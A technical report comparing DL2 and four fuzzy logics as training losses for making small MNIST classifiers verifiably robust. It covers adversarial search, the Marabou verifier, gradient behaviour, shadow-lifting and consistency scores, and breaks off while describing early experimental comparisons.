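# DL2, Gödel, Łukasiewicz, product and Yager logics compared as training losses for verified neural networks

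## Training a network on a property and then checking it

A neural network that performs well on its training examples may still break rules its designers care about. For example, a network that reads handwritten digits may label a 7 correctly but call it a 9 after someone changes the pixels by amounts too small to notice. Formal verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that no such change exists. For most networks, this proof is impossible because such changes do exist. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) ran a verifier on accurate networks trained only on data, and it confirmed robustness for between 0 and 1.5% of the test images.

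Researchers therefore train a network for the property before they try to verify it, and return to training if the proof fails. *Differentiable Logics for Neural Network Training and Verification* (Slusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2022) calls this loop continuous verification. For the training step, a differentiable logic translates the logical statement of the property into a number that gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, can improve. This report mainly covers five such logics. DL2 (Deep Learning with Differentiable Logics), from 2019, was built for neural networks. Gödel, Łukasiewicz, product and Yager logic are fuzzy logics, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). The five differ mainly in how they score an "and", an "or" or an "if" whose parts are only partly true.

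These logics can be compared by training the same network under each one and counting the properties a verifier can then prove. A few studies have compared the logics since 2023, but even fewer ran a verifier on the trained networks.

The running example is a network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a public collection of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each greyscale and 28 by 28 pixels. The network takes the 784 pixel values and returns a score for each of the ten digits, and its answer is the digit with the highest score. The property to enforce is that the answer stays correct as long as no pixel changes by more than a radius ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1, all the pixels may change at once, each by up to 0.1. The permitted images form a cube in 784 dimensions around the original. The cube has 2<sup>784</sup> corners, roughly a 1 followed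 by 236 zeros, so nobody can check the property by trying them all.

### The training objective

Ordinary training minimises a prediction loss, a number that falls as the network gives the right digit a higher share of the total score. Training on a property adds a logic loss, the penalty that the chosen logic assigns to the network for violating the property. In the form that Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, use, the objective is

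$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(\hat x,\hat y)}\Big[\, L_{\text{pred}}(\hat y, f_\theta(\hat x)) \;+\; \lambda \max_{x \in B_\varepsilon(\hat x)} L_{\text{logic}}(\hat y, f_\theta(x)) \Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $\hat x$ is a training image with label $\hat y$, and $B_\varepsilon(\hat x)$ is the cube around that image. The first term uses only the original image, and the second uses the worst image in the cube because the property must hold throughout the cube.

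The weight λ sets how much the property counts relative to the predictions. A λ that suits one logic may leave another with hardly any influence, because the logics work on different scales. DL2's penalty has no upper limit, while a fuzzy loss (one minus the truth value) stays between 0 and 1. For this reason, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2024) switched to an automatic balancing method in *Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints*, having concluded that hand-tuned weights had made their earlier comparison unfair.

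In each training step, the program first holds the weights fixed and searches each cube for the image with the highest logic loss. It then holds those images fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss.

Finding the true worst image is NP-hard, as *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes, which means that no known method does it efficiently in general. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of their training method. PGD works out for every pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss, moves every pixel a small step α in that direction, and then pushes any pixel that has left the cube back to its edge:

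$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{B_\varepsilon(\hat x)}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L_{\text{logic}}\big)\Big)$$

Π is the projection back into the cube. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.40, ε is 0.1 and the step is 0.03. Three brightening steps take it to 0.49. A fourth would take it to 0.52, so the projection sets it to 0.50. The search runs a few dozen such steps, often from each of several random starting points, and keeps the worst image it finds.

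PGD can fail because of its settings alone. Croce and Hein (2020) proposed AutoPGD in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It adapts the step size during the search and reached higher losses than PGD with a fixed step. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan used AutoPGD with 20 to 40 steps and 3 to 70 random restarts in training, and doubled the number of steps for testing.

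The weight update then uses the gradient of the loss at the image returned by the search. This may not improve the worst case, because a different image may become the worst one once the weights change. Madry and colleagues cite Danskin's theorem, which justifies the step for continuously differentiable functions at a true maximum. Common networks and several of the fuzzy connectives are not differentiable everywhere, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so the theorem makes the method plausible but does not guarantee that it works.

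In ordinary adversarial training, the search maximises the prediction loss, as in the PGD formula in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024). In training with a differentiable logic, the search normally maximises the same logic loss that the weights are meant to reduce. The choice of logic therefore affects both the penalty and which images the search finds to penalise. If the original image already satisfies the property, the loss under DL2 and the fuzzy logics is flat there, as Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues point out, so PGD has no direction to follow. The search may then return a harmless image even though a violation lies nearby, and the network learns nothing from that image.

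### Four ways to score the result

Casadio and colleagues defined three measures of how well a network satisfies a property. The later comparisons used them alongside ordinary accuracy. All four are averages over test images.

| Measure | Name in the papers | A test image counts if |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction accuracy | PAcc | the network labels the unaltered image correctly |
| Satisfaction on random samples | Constraint accuracy, CAcc | the property holds at a random point in the cube (or, with several points, the image counts for the share at which it holds) |
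| Attack score | Constraint security, CSec | a gradient-based search finds no violation in the cube |
| Verified rate | (Verified) constraint satisfaction, CSat | a verifier proves that the cube contains no violation |

Random sampling is the weakest test. Violations tend to occupy small regions of a very large space, so a random point almost never lands in one. Using random sampling, Casadio and colleagues got 100% on one robustness property and over 98% on another. They judged these figures deceptively high and left the measure out of their detailed discussion.

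The attack score is more demanding, but it can only err in one direction. Suppose a verifier has proved that a certain 7 stays a 7 throughout its cube. Any attack must return some image from that cube, the network will read that image as a 7, and so the 7 also counts towards the attack score. Every image in the verified rate is in the attack score too. The reverse does not hold, because an attack that comes back empty-handed may have missed a violation. On the same images, property and radius, then,

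$$\text{verified rate} \;\le\; \text{share of images where the property truly holds} \;\le\; \text{attack score}$$

The attack score overshoots more when the attack is weaker. This makes logics hard to compare if the attack on each network maximises the loss of the logic that trained it, because a logic with a flat, uninformative loss produces a weak attack and can earn a high score for that reason alone. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues therefore attacked each network twice, once with the loss of its own logic and once with a common loss taken from Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), a newer logic of their own. The common attack makes the scores more comparable, although it too can miss violations.

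### What a verifier adds, and what it costs

Both of the verified comparisons discussed later used Marabou, a verifier that *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. Marabou takes the network and the negation of the property as a set of constraints and searches for values that satisfy all of them. In the running example, it searches for an image inside the cube for which a wrong digit scores higher than the true one. If it finds such an image, it returns it as a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for the whole cube, and Marabou can produce a certificate for a separate checker to confirm.

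Marabou is sound and complete for networks built from piecewise-linear parts, meaning that its answers are right and that it would always reach one given unlimited time, but it can take a long time. Most of these networks consist of ReLU units, which have two states: they pass a positive value through unchanged or replace a negative one with 0. Once the state of every unit is known, the remaining problem is linear, and standard methods solve it quickly. However, *n* units can have up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations of states, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Marabou reduces the work by computing bounds on each unit, which often determine its state in advance, and splits into cases only where they do not.

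A time limit is therefore unavoidable, so a query can also time out with neither a proof nor a counterexample. Both verified comparisons gave Marabou 30 seconds per query, but they treated timeouts differently, which changes the verified rate. If 100 images produced 40 proofs, 20 counterexamples and 40 timeouts, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues would report 40% verified and 40% unknown. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan left timeouts out of the denominator, which would give 40 out of 60, or 67%. The true share of images that satisfy the property could be anywhere from 40 to 80%. Leaving out timeouts can push the reported rate above the true share, so the inequality above applies only when every image stays in the count.

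Because of timeouts, a logic can raise the verified rate either by making the network robust around more images or by making it easier to analyse, so that the verifier can prove more true properties within the time limit. Both help someone who needs the proof, but only the first makes the network safer. A different verifier might also settle some of the queries that Marabou does not. Marabou came second in the field's annual competition in 2023. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) rank seven tools, not including Marabou, and still call neural network verification an open problem.

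The computing time required limits these experiments to very small networks. Casadio and colleagues cut their hidden layer from 100 units to 30 before they ran Marabou. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan used two convolutional layers with 4 and 8 filters, followed by layers of 16 and 10 units. In the 2026 study, networks of about that size took roughly 3 days and 17 hours to train and 8 days and 19 hours to verify, even though the verifier checked only a sample of the test images. The findings about the logics therefore cover only networks far smaller than those in ordinary use.

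Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) developed Vehicle, a language in which an engineer specifies a property once and compiles it for both training and verification. Without it, the engineer writes the property once as a training loss, again as a verifier query, and perhaps a third time for an interactive theorem prover, a program in which people build machine-checked proofs about the wider system. Nothing then ensures that the versions mean the same thing. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan used Vehicle only to run Marabou, and took their training losses from their own code.

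### The properties

The comparisons use three versions of robustness, and a proof of one can guarantee much less than a proof of another. Each version is a condition that must hold for every $x$ in the cube around $\hat x$. In these conditions, $c$ is the true digit and $f(x)_i$ is the score of digit $i$.

- Classification robustness: $f(x)_c \ge f(x)_i$ for every digit $i$. The true digit keeps the highest score. This is the property of the running case.
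- Strong classification robustness: $f(x)_c \ge \delta$. The true digit's score stays above a fixed threshold δ.
- Standard robustness: $\|f(x) - f(\hat x)\| \le \delta$. The scores stay close to what they were for the original image, whether or not the original answer was right.

DL2 introduced the threshold version because "the class with the highest score" is not a differentiable expression. It applied the threshold to probabilities, with δ at 0.52, which guarantees the label because a digit with more than half the probability must be the most probable one. Marabou cannot handle softmax, the function that turns raw scores into probabilities, so the verified studies apply the threshold to the raw scores, which do not give that guarantee. With δ at 3, an image of a 7 can keep a score of 3.5 for 7 while its score for 9 rises to 5, and the property holds although the network now reads a 9.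 A network can also satisfy the property trivially by raising all ten scores. A high verified rate for strong classification robustness on raw scores therefore does not show that labels stay the same.

How much the losses from these logics can differ also depends on the property. Strong classification robustness is a single comparison with no "and", so fuzzy logics that share a rule for comparisons produce the same loss. Classification robustness uses "and" to join comparisons with each rival digit, and the losses can differ because the logics define "and" differently.

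Standard robustness concerns how much the network's scores change, not whether its label is correct. In an example from Casadio and colleagues, a network classifies an ambiguous image as a 7 with 51% confidence. A drop to 49% can change the label, which violates classification robustness even though the scores have barely changed. A rise to 91% keeps the label but violates standard robustness. Casadio and colleagues checked standard robustness with Marabou, whereas Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan reported that their tools could not verify it because it compares two runs of the network.

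Some properties cover whole ranges of inputs rather than the surroundings of a data point. The ten benchmark properties for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, cover ranges of speeds, distances and angles. The system's prototype controller consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each, which convert sensor readings about the aircraft and a nearby intruder into advice on whether to turn. Its training data is not public, according to *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues, 2025).

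## The five logics and what theory predicted

A differentiable logic has one formula for comparisons, such as "the score for 9 is at most the score for 7", and one for each connective, such as "and". A program applies these formulas to a property, starting with its innermost parts, to compute a single number for the whole property.

In the table, $x$ and $y$ are ordinary numbers such as scores, while $a$ and $b$ are the values of two statements. These values are penalties in DL2 and truth values in the fuzzy logics. The fuzzy comparison uses the relative difference $r(x,y)=\max(x-y,0)/(\lvert x\rvert+\lvert y\rvert)$, the amount by which $x$ exceeds $y$ as a share of their combined size. The formulas come from Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan.

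| Logic | Range | a and b | a or b | not a | if a then b | x is at most y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 0 (true) upwards without limit | $a+b$ | $ab$ | no formula | "not a, or b" | $\max(x-y,0)$ |
| Gödel | 0 (false) to 1 (true) | $\min(a,b)$ | $\max(a,b)$ | $1-a$ | 1 if $a\le b$, otherwise $b$ | $1-r(x,y)$ |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 to 1 | $\max(0,a+b-1)$ | $\min(1,a+b)$ | $1-a$ | $\min(1,1-a+b)$ | $1-r(x,y)$ |
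| Product | 0 to 1 | $ab$ | $a+b-ab$ | $1-a$ | $1-a+ab$; or 1 if $a\le b$, otherwise $b/a$ | $1-r(x,y)$ |
| Yager, exponent $p\ge 1$ | 0 to 1 | $\max(0,\,1-((1-a)^p+(1-b)^p)^{1/p})$ | $\min(1,(a^p+b^p)^{1/p})$ | $1-a$ | $b^a$ (1 if both are 0) | $1-r(x,y)$ |

DL2 measures how much a statement is violated rather than how true it is. The penalty for "x ≤ y" is the amount by which x exceeds y, or 0 if it does not. "And" adds the penalties, so the total is 0 only if every part holds. "Or" multiplies them, so the total is 0 if any part holds. DL2 has no formula for "not", so the program rewrites "not (x ≤ y)" as "y < x". It treats "y < x" as "y ≤ x and y ≠ x", where the second part has a fixed penalty if the two numbers are equal.

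In the fuzzy logics, "and" is a t-norm, a function of two truth values $a$ and $b$ whose result does not depend on their order or grouping, never decreases when either value increases, and equals $b$ when $a$ is 1. "Or" is derived from "and", because "$a$ or $b$" is equivalent to "not (not $a$ and not $b$)".

The four t-norms look less alike than they are. Let $u=1-a$ and $v=1-b$ be the shortfalls of the two parts from full truth. The loss of "a and b" is one minus its truth value, which works out as

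$$\text{Gödel: } \max(u,v) \qquad \text{Yager: } \min\big(1,(u^p+v^p)^{1/p}\big) \qquad \text{product: } u+v-uv \qquad \text{Łukasiewicz: } \min(1,u+v)$$

Gödel logic's "and" penalizes only the larger of two shortfalls, while Łukasiewicz logic's penalizes their sum, up to a cap of 1. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) points out that Yager logic is the same as Łukasiewicz logic when its exponent is 1 and approaches Gödel logic as the exponent grows. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues set the exponent to 2, which combines the shortfalls by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. DL2's "and" is the Łukasiewicz sum without the cap, so the two logics differ mainly in how they score a comparison.

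### The comparison that fuzzy logics lacked

Fuzzy logics traditionally start from statements that already have a truth value, such as "this person is tall", so they have no rule for assigning one to a comparison between two numbers. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) added such a rule. Its tables give a formula based on the hyperbolic tangent of the difference, but in its worked example "5 ≤ 3" has the truth value 0.75, which is one minus the relative difference of 2/8. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan adopted the relative difference and put absolute values in the denominator so that it works for any real numbers.

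This choice affects training at least as much as the choice of "and". Under the fuzzy logics' relative difference, 21 ≤ 20 is as bad a violation as 21,000 ≤ 20,000, which Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan consider intuitive. DL2 assigns them penalties of 1 and 1,000. However, adding the same amount to both sides changes the relative difference but not DL2's penalty. If the true digit scores 3 and a rival scores 4, the relative difference is 1/7, or 0.143. Adding 10 to both lowers it to 1/27, or 0.037, though the network's answer is just as wrong. A network can therefore reduce a fuzzy loss by raising all its scores, and DL2's penalty by shrinking them all towards zero.

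Raw scores can also be negative. If the rival's score is positive and the true digit's is negative, the relative difference is exactly 1 whatever their sizes. The comparison is then completely false, and small changes to the scores do not change the loss, so it provides no gradient for correcting some of the worst answers. Probabilities avoid this problem because they are never negative.

### Reichenbach, Goguen and Kleene–Dienes

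These three names belong to formulas for "if", but some studies use them for whole logics. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) describes two standard ways to build an "if" from the other connectives. An S-implication defines "if $a$ then $b$" as "not $a$, or $b$". An R-implication gives it the largest truth value $t$ for which "$a$ and $t$" is no truer than $b$.

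| "And" | S-implication | R-implication |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Kleene–Dienes: $\max(1-a,b)$ | Gödel: 1 if $a\le b$, otherwise $b$ |
| Multiplication | Reichenbach: $1-a+ab$ | Goguen: 1 if $a\le b$, otherwise $b/a$ |
| Łukasiewicz | $\min(1,1-a+b)$ | the same formula |

"Reichenbach logic" and "Goguen logic" are both product logic, and "Kleene–Dienes logic" is Gödel logic with a different "if". For a property without an "if", such as classification robustness within a given cube, the two versions of each logic produce identical losses. The labels are also not always consistent. Ślusarz and colleagues use the name Gödel for minimum and maximum together with the Kleene–Dienes implication. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan use $b^a$ as the implication in Yager logic, although it is neither the S- nor the R-implication of Yager's own connectives, while Affeldt and colleagues use the R-implication.

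For rules that do contain an "if", the choice matters a lot, because a network can satisfy such a rule either by making the conclusion truer or by making the premise less true. In an example from van Krieken and colleagues, a network describes a photograph. It gives 0.9 to "object 1 is a chair" and 0.95 to "object 2 is part of object 1", but 0.5 to "object 2 is a cushion" and 0.1 to "object 2 is an armrest". The rule is that any part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest. In product logic, the premise has a truth value of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 and the conclusion 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.55.

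Under the Reichenbach implication, the rule's truth value rises by 0.855 per unit increase in the conclusion and by 0.45 per unit decrease in the premise. Training therefore mainly makes the sensible correction of increasing the network's confidence that it sees a cushion. The Gödel implication has zero slope with respect to the premise, so training on the rule can never lower the network's confidence that object 1 is a chair. The Goguen implication has a slope of $1/a$ with respect to the conclusion wherever the rule is not yet satisfied, where $a$ is the truth value of the premise. If the premise has a truth value of only 0.1 and the conclusion 0.05, the slope is 10, so a rule that hardly applies has a very strong effect on training.

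Van Krieken and colleagues concluded that many fuzzy operators, including some of the best known, are highly unsuitable for gradient descent. They proposed sigmoidal implications, which pass an existing implication through an S-shaped curve to improve its gradients. When they trained networks on partly labelled data, the largest gains came from mixing operators from different logics, although such mixtures no longer obey the usual logical laws. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan tested only matching sets of operators, so their comparison leaves out such mixtures.

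Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan also examined DL2's implication and concluded that it can never push the premise towards falsehood. Their derivation writes "not a" as $1-a$, a negation that DL2 does not have. Under DL2's own rules, "if A ≥ 0.6 then B ≥ C" becomes "A < 0.6, or B ≥ C". Leaving aside the constant that applies when A is exactly 0.6, the penalty is

$$\max(A-0.6,\,0)\cdot\max(C-B,\,0)$$

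If A is 0.8 and C exceeds B by 0.3, the penalty is 0.06, and it falls when A falls. The criticism therefore does not hold for implications between comparisons, which are the only kind DL2 can express.

### One violation under five logics

Suppose the network from the running example takes an image of a 7 and outputs scores of 3.0 for 7, 3.5 for 9 and 4.0 for 1. If 9 and 1 are the only rivals, classification robustness requires "3.5 ≤ 3.0 and 4.0 ≤ 3.0", and both parts are false.

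DL2 assigns penalties of 0.5 and 1.0, for a total loss of 1.5. For the fuzzy logics, the relative differences are 0.5/6.5 = 0.077 and 1.0/7.0 = 0.143, so the truth values are 0.923 and 0.857. Gödel logic uses the lower truth value, for a loss of 0.143. Łukasiewicz logic adds the relative differences, for a loss of 0.220. Product logic multiplies the truth values to get 0.791, for a loss of 0.209. Yager logic with exponent 2 takes the square root of 0.077² + 0.143², for a loss of 0.162.

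The last two columns of the next table give the slope of the loss with respect to each rival's score in this first case. A larger slope means training pushes that score down harder.

| Logic | Loss, rivals at 3.5 and 4.0 | Loss, rivals at 3.5 and 2.0 | Slope for the rival at 3.5 | Slope for the rival at 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Gödel | 0.143 | 0.077 | 0 | 0.122 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.220 | 0.077 | 0.142 | 0.122 |
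| Product | 0.209 | 0.077 | 0.122 | 0.113 |
| Yager (exponent 2) | 0.162 | 0.077 | 0.067 | 0.108 |

Łukasiewicz and product logic give slightly more weight to the smaller violation, because the relative difference levels off as the gap between two scores grows. Yager logic gives most of the weight to the larger violation, and Gödel logic gives the smaller one none.

In the second case, the score for 1 drops to 2.0, so only the 9 still beats the 7. The satisfied comparison has a truth value of 1, and every t-norm then returns the truth value of the other part. All four fuzzy losses therefore equal 0.077, and their gradients are also equal because the truth value of a satisfied comparison is constant. For classification robustness, the choice among the four fuzzy logics affects a weight update only if the search during training finds an image on which at least two rivals beat the true digit.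 The four never differ on strong classification robustness, which has no "and".

### Where the gradients vanish

The slope of each logic's "and" with respect to one part measures how strongly training pushes the network to improve that part while the other stays fixed. Differentiating the formulas gives the following slopes, where $S=(1-a)^p+(1-b)^p$ for Yager logic.

| Logic | Slope of "a and b" with respect to a | Where the slope is zero |
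|---|---|---|
| DL2 | 1 | nowhere |
| Gödel | 1 if $a<b$, 0 if $a>b$ | whenever a is the truer part |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 if $a+b>1$, 0 if $a+b<1$ | on half of all pairs of truth values |
| Product | $b$ | only at $b=0$, but small when b is small |
| Yager | $(1-a)^{p-1}S^{1/p-1}$ if $S<1$, 0 if $S>1$ | with exponent 2, on about 21% of all pairs |

(The corresponding table in Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan has the condition for Yager logic the wrong way round.)

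These zero regions grow with the number of parts, and digit classification has nine, one for each rival digit. The Łukasiewicz loss reaches its cap of 1 once the nine shortfalls add up to 1, for example when the true digit scores 3.0 and every rival scores 3.75. Beyond that point, the loss stays at 1 and the slope is zero for every part. If the nine truth values were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the Łukasiewicz slope would be non-zero in one case in 362,880, and the Yager slope with exponent 2 in about 0.6% of cases. A network that has learned anything does not produce such random values, so these figures overstate the problem. The problem is most likely to matter early in training or at a large radius, when many rivals outscore the true digit at once.

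Product logic has no region where the slope is exactly zero, but the slope for each part of an "and" is the product of the other parts' values. With nine parts at 0.5 each, that is 0.5⁸, or about 0.004. Van Krieken and colleagues warned about this weakness, and Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan accordingly describe product logic's "and" as unsuitable for learning and Yager's as suitable. Automatically balancing the two losses can compensate for a slope that is uniformly small, but not for one that is zero.

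DL2 looks best by this measure because its "and" passes on the full gradient from every failing part. But like the fuzzy logics, it provides no gradient from a comparison that already holds.

### Shadow-lifting and the impossibility theorem

The most influential prediction came from robotics. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, studied how to reward a robot that is learning a task written in Signal Temporal Logic, a language for conditions over time. The usual score for "A and B" was the minimum of the two parts, so "0.1 and 0.9" scored no better than "0.1 and 0.2", and the worse part overshadowed any progress on the other. They called an "and" shadow-lifting if raising one part alone raises the total whenever all parts start at the same non-zero value.

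Only DL2 and product logic have this property, which suggests that they should train better than Gödel, Łukasiewicz and Yager logic. Later experiments tested this prediction. The three logics that lack the property differ greatly in where they fail. Gödel logic fails at every such point. With two parts, Łukasiewicz logic fails only when both truth values are at or below 0.5, and Yager logic with exponent 2 only when they are at or below about 0.29. With nine parts, the thresholds rise to about 0.89 and 0.67. For mild violations, then, Łukasiewicz logic rewards partial progress as fully as DL2's sum does.

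The original experiments also give mixed support. Varnai and Dimarogonas simulated a robot that had to keep visiting two regions, and ran each scoring rule 25 times at each of three levels of guidance. Their own shadow-lifting rule satisfied the task 20–25% faster than the minimum. But without guidance, it led to a feasible solution in 60% of runs, against 84% for the minimum. An older rule based on arithmetic and geometric means is also shadow-lifting, and it did worst. With weak guidance, it succeeded in 28% of runs, while the other two succeeded in all of them. Varnai and Dimarogonas suspected that the causes were its abrupt jumps in value and its large rewards for improving a single part. The learning method also differed from the one used for image classifiers, because it tried random variations of the robot's controls instead of following a gradient through a network.

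Shadow-lifting has a price. An "and" is idempotent if "a and a" has the same value as a, and associative if the grouping of several parts does not matter. The impossibility theorem that the literature credits to Varnai and Dimarogonas is that no "and" can be idempotent, associative and shadow-lifting all at once. The proof is short if shadow-lifting means that the value strictly increases with each part, as in the definition of Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues. Write $A(a,b)$ for the "and", take $a<b$, and let $c=A(a,b)$. Associativity and then idempotence give

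$$A(a,c)=A(a,A(a,b))=A(A(a,a),b)=A(a,b)$$

$$A(c,b)=A(A(a,b),b)=A(a,A(b,b))=A(a,b)$$

Because $A$ strictly increases with its second part, the first line implies $c=b$. Because it also strictly increases with its first part, the second line implies $c=a$. These cannot both be true, since $a$ and $b$ differ.

The theorem that no "and" can be idempotent, associative and shadow-lifting needs all three conditions. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan leave out idempotence and write that no "and" can be both associative and shadow-lifting. Multiplication is a counterexample, since it is associative and, for positive truth values, the product rises whenever either factor does. The theorem doesn't rule it out because it isn't idempotent (0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25). The omission probably goes back to the original paper, where Varnai and Dimarogonas first require idempotence and then remark that shadow-lifting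 rules out associativity. Their example reduces both {1, 1, 1+ε} and {1, 1+ε, 1+ε} to {1, 1+ε}, which only works if repeated values can be merged.

By the theorem, each logic must lack at least one of idempotence, associativity and shadow-lifting. Gödel logic lacks shadow-lifting. DL2 and product logic lack idempotence, so stating the same condition twice doubles its penalty in DL2, whereas it changes nothing in Gödel logic. The "and" that Varnai and Dimarogonas designed lacks associativity. Łukasiewicz and Yager logics lack both idempotence and shadow-lifting, although the theorem requires only one property to be missing.

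### Consistency scores

A different test measures how well a logic preserves tautologies, statements that are true by their form alone, such as "P or not P". *Evaluating Relaxations of Logic for Neural Networks* (2021) introduced this measure, which is the tautology's average truth value when the truth values of its parts range evenly from 0 to 1. A perfectly consistent logic scores 1. If P has truth value $p$, Gödel logic gives "P or not P" the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, which averages 0.75. Product logic gives $1-p(1-p)$, which averages 0.83. Łukasiewicz logic gives $p+(1-p)$, which is always 1.

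Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan averaged the score over 22 tautologies.

| Logic and implication | Average consistency |
|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 0.93 |
| Product, sigmoidal Reichenbach | 0.92 |
| Product, Goguen | 0.87 |
| Product, Reichenbach | 0.79 |
| Gödel, Kleene–Dienes | 0.75 |
| Yager | 0.75 |
| Gödel, Gödel | 0.60 |

DL2 has no score, because it lacks a general negation and its basic statements are comparisons, not free truth values.

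This ranking puts Łukasiewicz logic first, which conflicts with the ranking from shadow-lifting. It depends heavily on the implication. The two versions of Gödel logic share their "and" and "or" but score 0.60 and 0.75, and the three versions of product logic range from 0.79 to 0.92. Differences in implication don't matter for a property made only of comparisons and "and". Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan recommend treating the score only as an indicator, because it depends on the choice of tautologies.

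### What the machine-checked proofs add

Much of this theory first appeared in hand-written proofs, some of them incomplete. *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2024) rewrote it in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. The paper confirmed that DL2 and product logic are shadow-lifting. When all $n$ parts have the same value $\rho$, the slope of "and" with respect to each part is 1 in DL2 and $\rho^{n-1}$ in product logic. The paper also completed the shadow-lifting proof for the "and" of Varnai and Dimarogonas, whose published sketch covered only one of two cases.

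The formalisation also exposed mistakes. In earlier work, the researchers had assumed that fuzzy comparisons always stay between 0 and 1, and they found errors when they had to prove it. For instance, without absolute values or an extra cut-off, the relative-difference formula gives "3 ≤ −1" a truth value of 1 − 4/2 = −1. They had also mistakenly tried to prove Yager logic sound by analogy with other fuzzy logics. A logic is sound if every statement it scores as completely true is true, and every statement it scores as completely false is false. Gödel and product logic are sound, and so is DL2 for statements without "not", but Łukasiewicz and Yager logic are not.

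Łukasiewicz and Yager logics can assign zero loss to a false "or" statement. In "5 ≤ 3 or 10 ≤ 6", both parts are false, but each has a truth value of 0.75. Łukasiewicz logic adds these values to get 1.5 and caps the result at 1. Yager logic with exponent 2 gets 1.06 and also caps it at 1. The loss is then zero in both logics, so training would have nothing to correct. Gödel logic gives 0.75 and product logic 0.94, so some loss remains. Classification robustness avoids the problem because an "and" reaches 1 only if every comparison holds.

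In their 2026 paper, Affeldt and colleagues extended the work in Rocq (formerly Coq). They fitted the logics into residuated lattices, an algebraic framework from fuzzy logic in which each logic's "and" determines its "if". This gives DL2 a new implication, whose penalty is the amount by which the conclusion's penalty exceeds the premise's. They also gave DL2 a sound system of proof rules, which it had lacked. Some of the logics they formalised differ from those used in training. For example, their negation for Gödel and product logic is 1 if the statement is completely false and 0 otherwise, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

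Affeldt and colleagues conclude that DL2 and product logic are the most promising for combining the algebraic framework, shadow-lifting and sound proof rules. They add that experiments alone cannot determine in a principled way how to design such logics. However, their criteria concern only the formulas and do not predict whether a network trained with them will be easier to verify.

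## 2023 to early 2025: rankings from test data and attacks

Theoretical work had supported DL2 and product logic on the basis of shadow-lifting, but Łukasiewicz logic on the basis of consistency scores. Three comparisons between 2023 and early 2025 tested the logics in training by measuring how often the trained networks satisfied a property on ordinary images, at random points or under attack, so none of the rankings in this section rests on a proof.

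### A first comparison at random points

Ślusarz and colleagues included a short training experiment in the paper that introduced the fuzzy logics' rule for comparisons. They designed the Logic of Differentiable Logics (LDL), a language in which an engineer writes a property once and then picks the logic that turns it into a loss. They built LDL into Vehicle and used it to train a two-layer network on MNIST for standard robustness. They varied the weights of the prediction loss and the logic loss and plotted how this affected accuracy and satisfaction of the property.

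They published the results only as a plot, without a table of numbers, and their only comment on the outcome is that it broadly agrees with trends in earlier work. They called the tests preliminary and left a thorough evaluation for later. They ran no verifier and state that the work does not attempt to verify neural networks.

The experiment also fell short of the paper's theory. LDL interprets "for every image in the cube" through the worst image in it, but finding that image was beyond the paper's scope, so the experiment used random points. In a later experiment by Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, an MNIST network trained on data alone satisfied standard robustness at 79.41% of random points but in only 0.02% of attacks. Even with exact numbers, a ranking from random points would therefore be little help in predicting which networks a verifier could prove robust.

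### Rules tested on unaltered images

*Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2023), a research preview, reported a figure for every logic but did not search for violations. Its properties were rules about how the network should divide its probabilities among the classes. They could not concern robustness, because the logic loss applied only to the training images themselves.

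When a network trains on the full data, a logic can do little to improve how often it satisfies such rules. In the original DL2 experiments, a network trained on data alone already satisfied a rule about similar classes 93.67% of the time, and DL2 raised this to 99.68%. The preview therefore made the task harder by using 10% of Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), 50% of CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles) and 90% of GTSRB (German traffic signs). It also gave 10% of the training images a wrong label. Each network trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the data.

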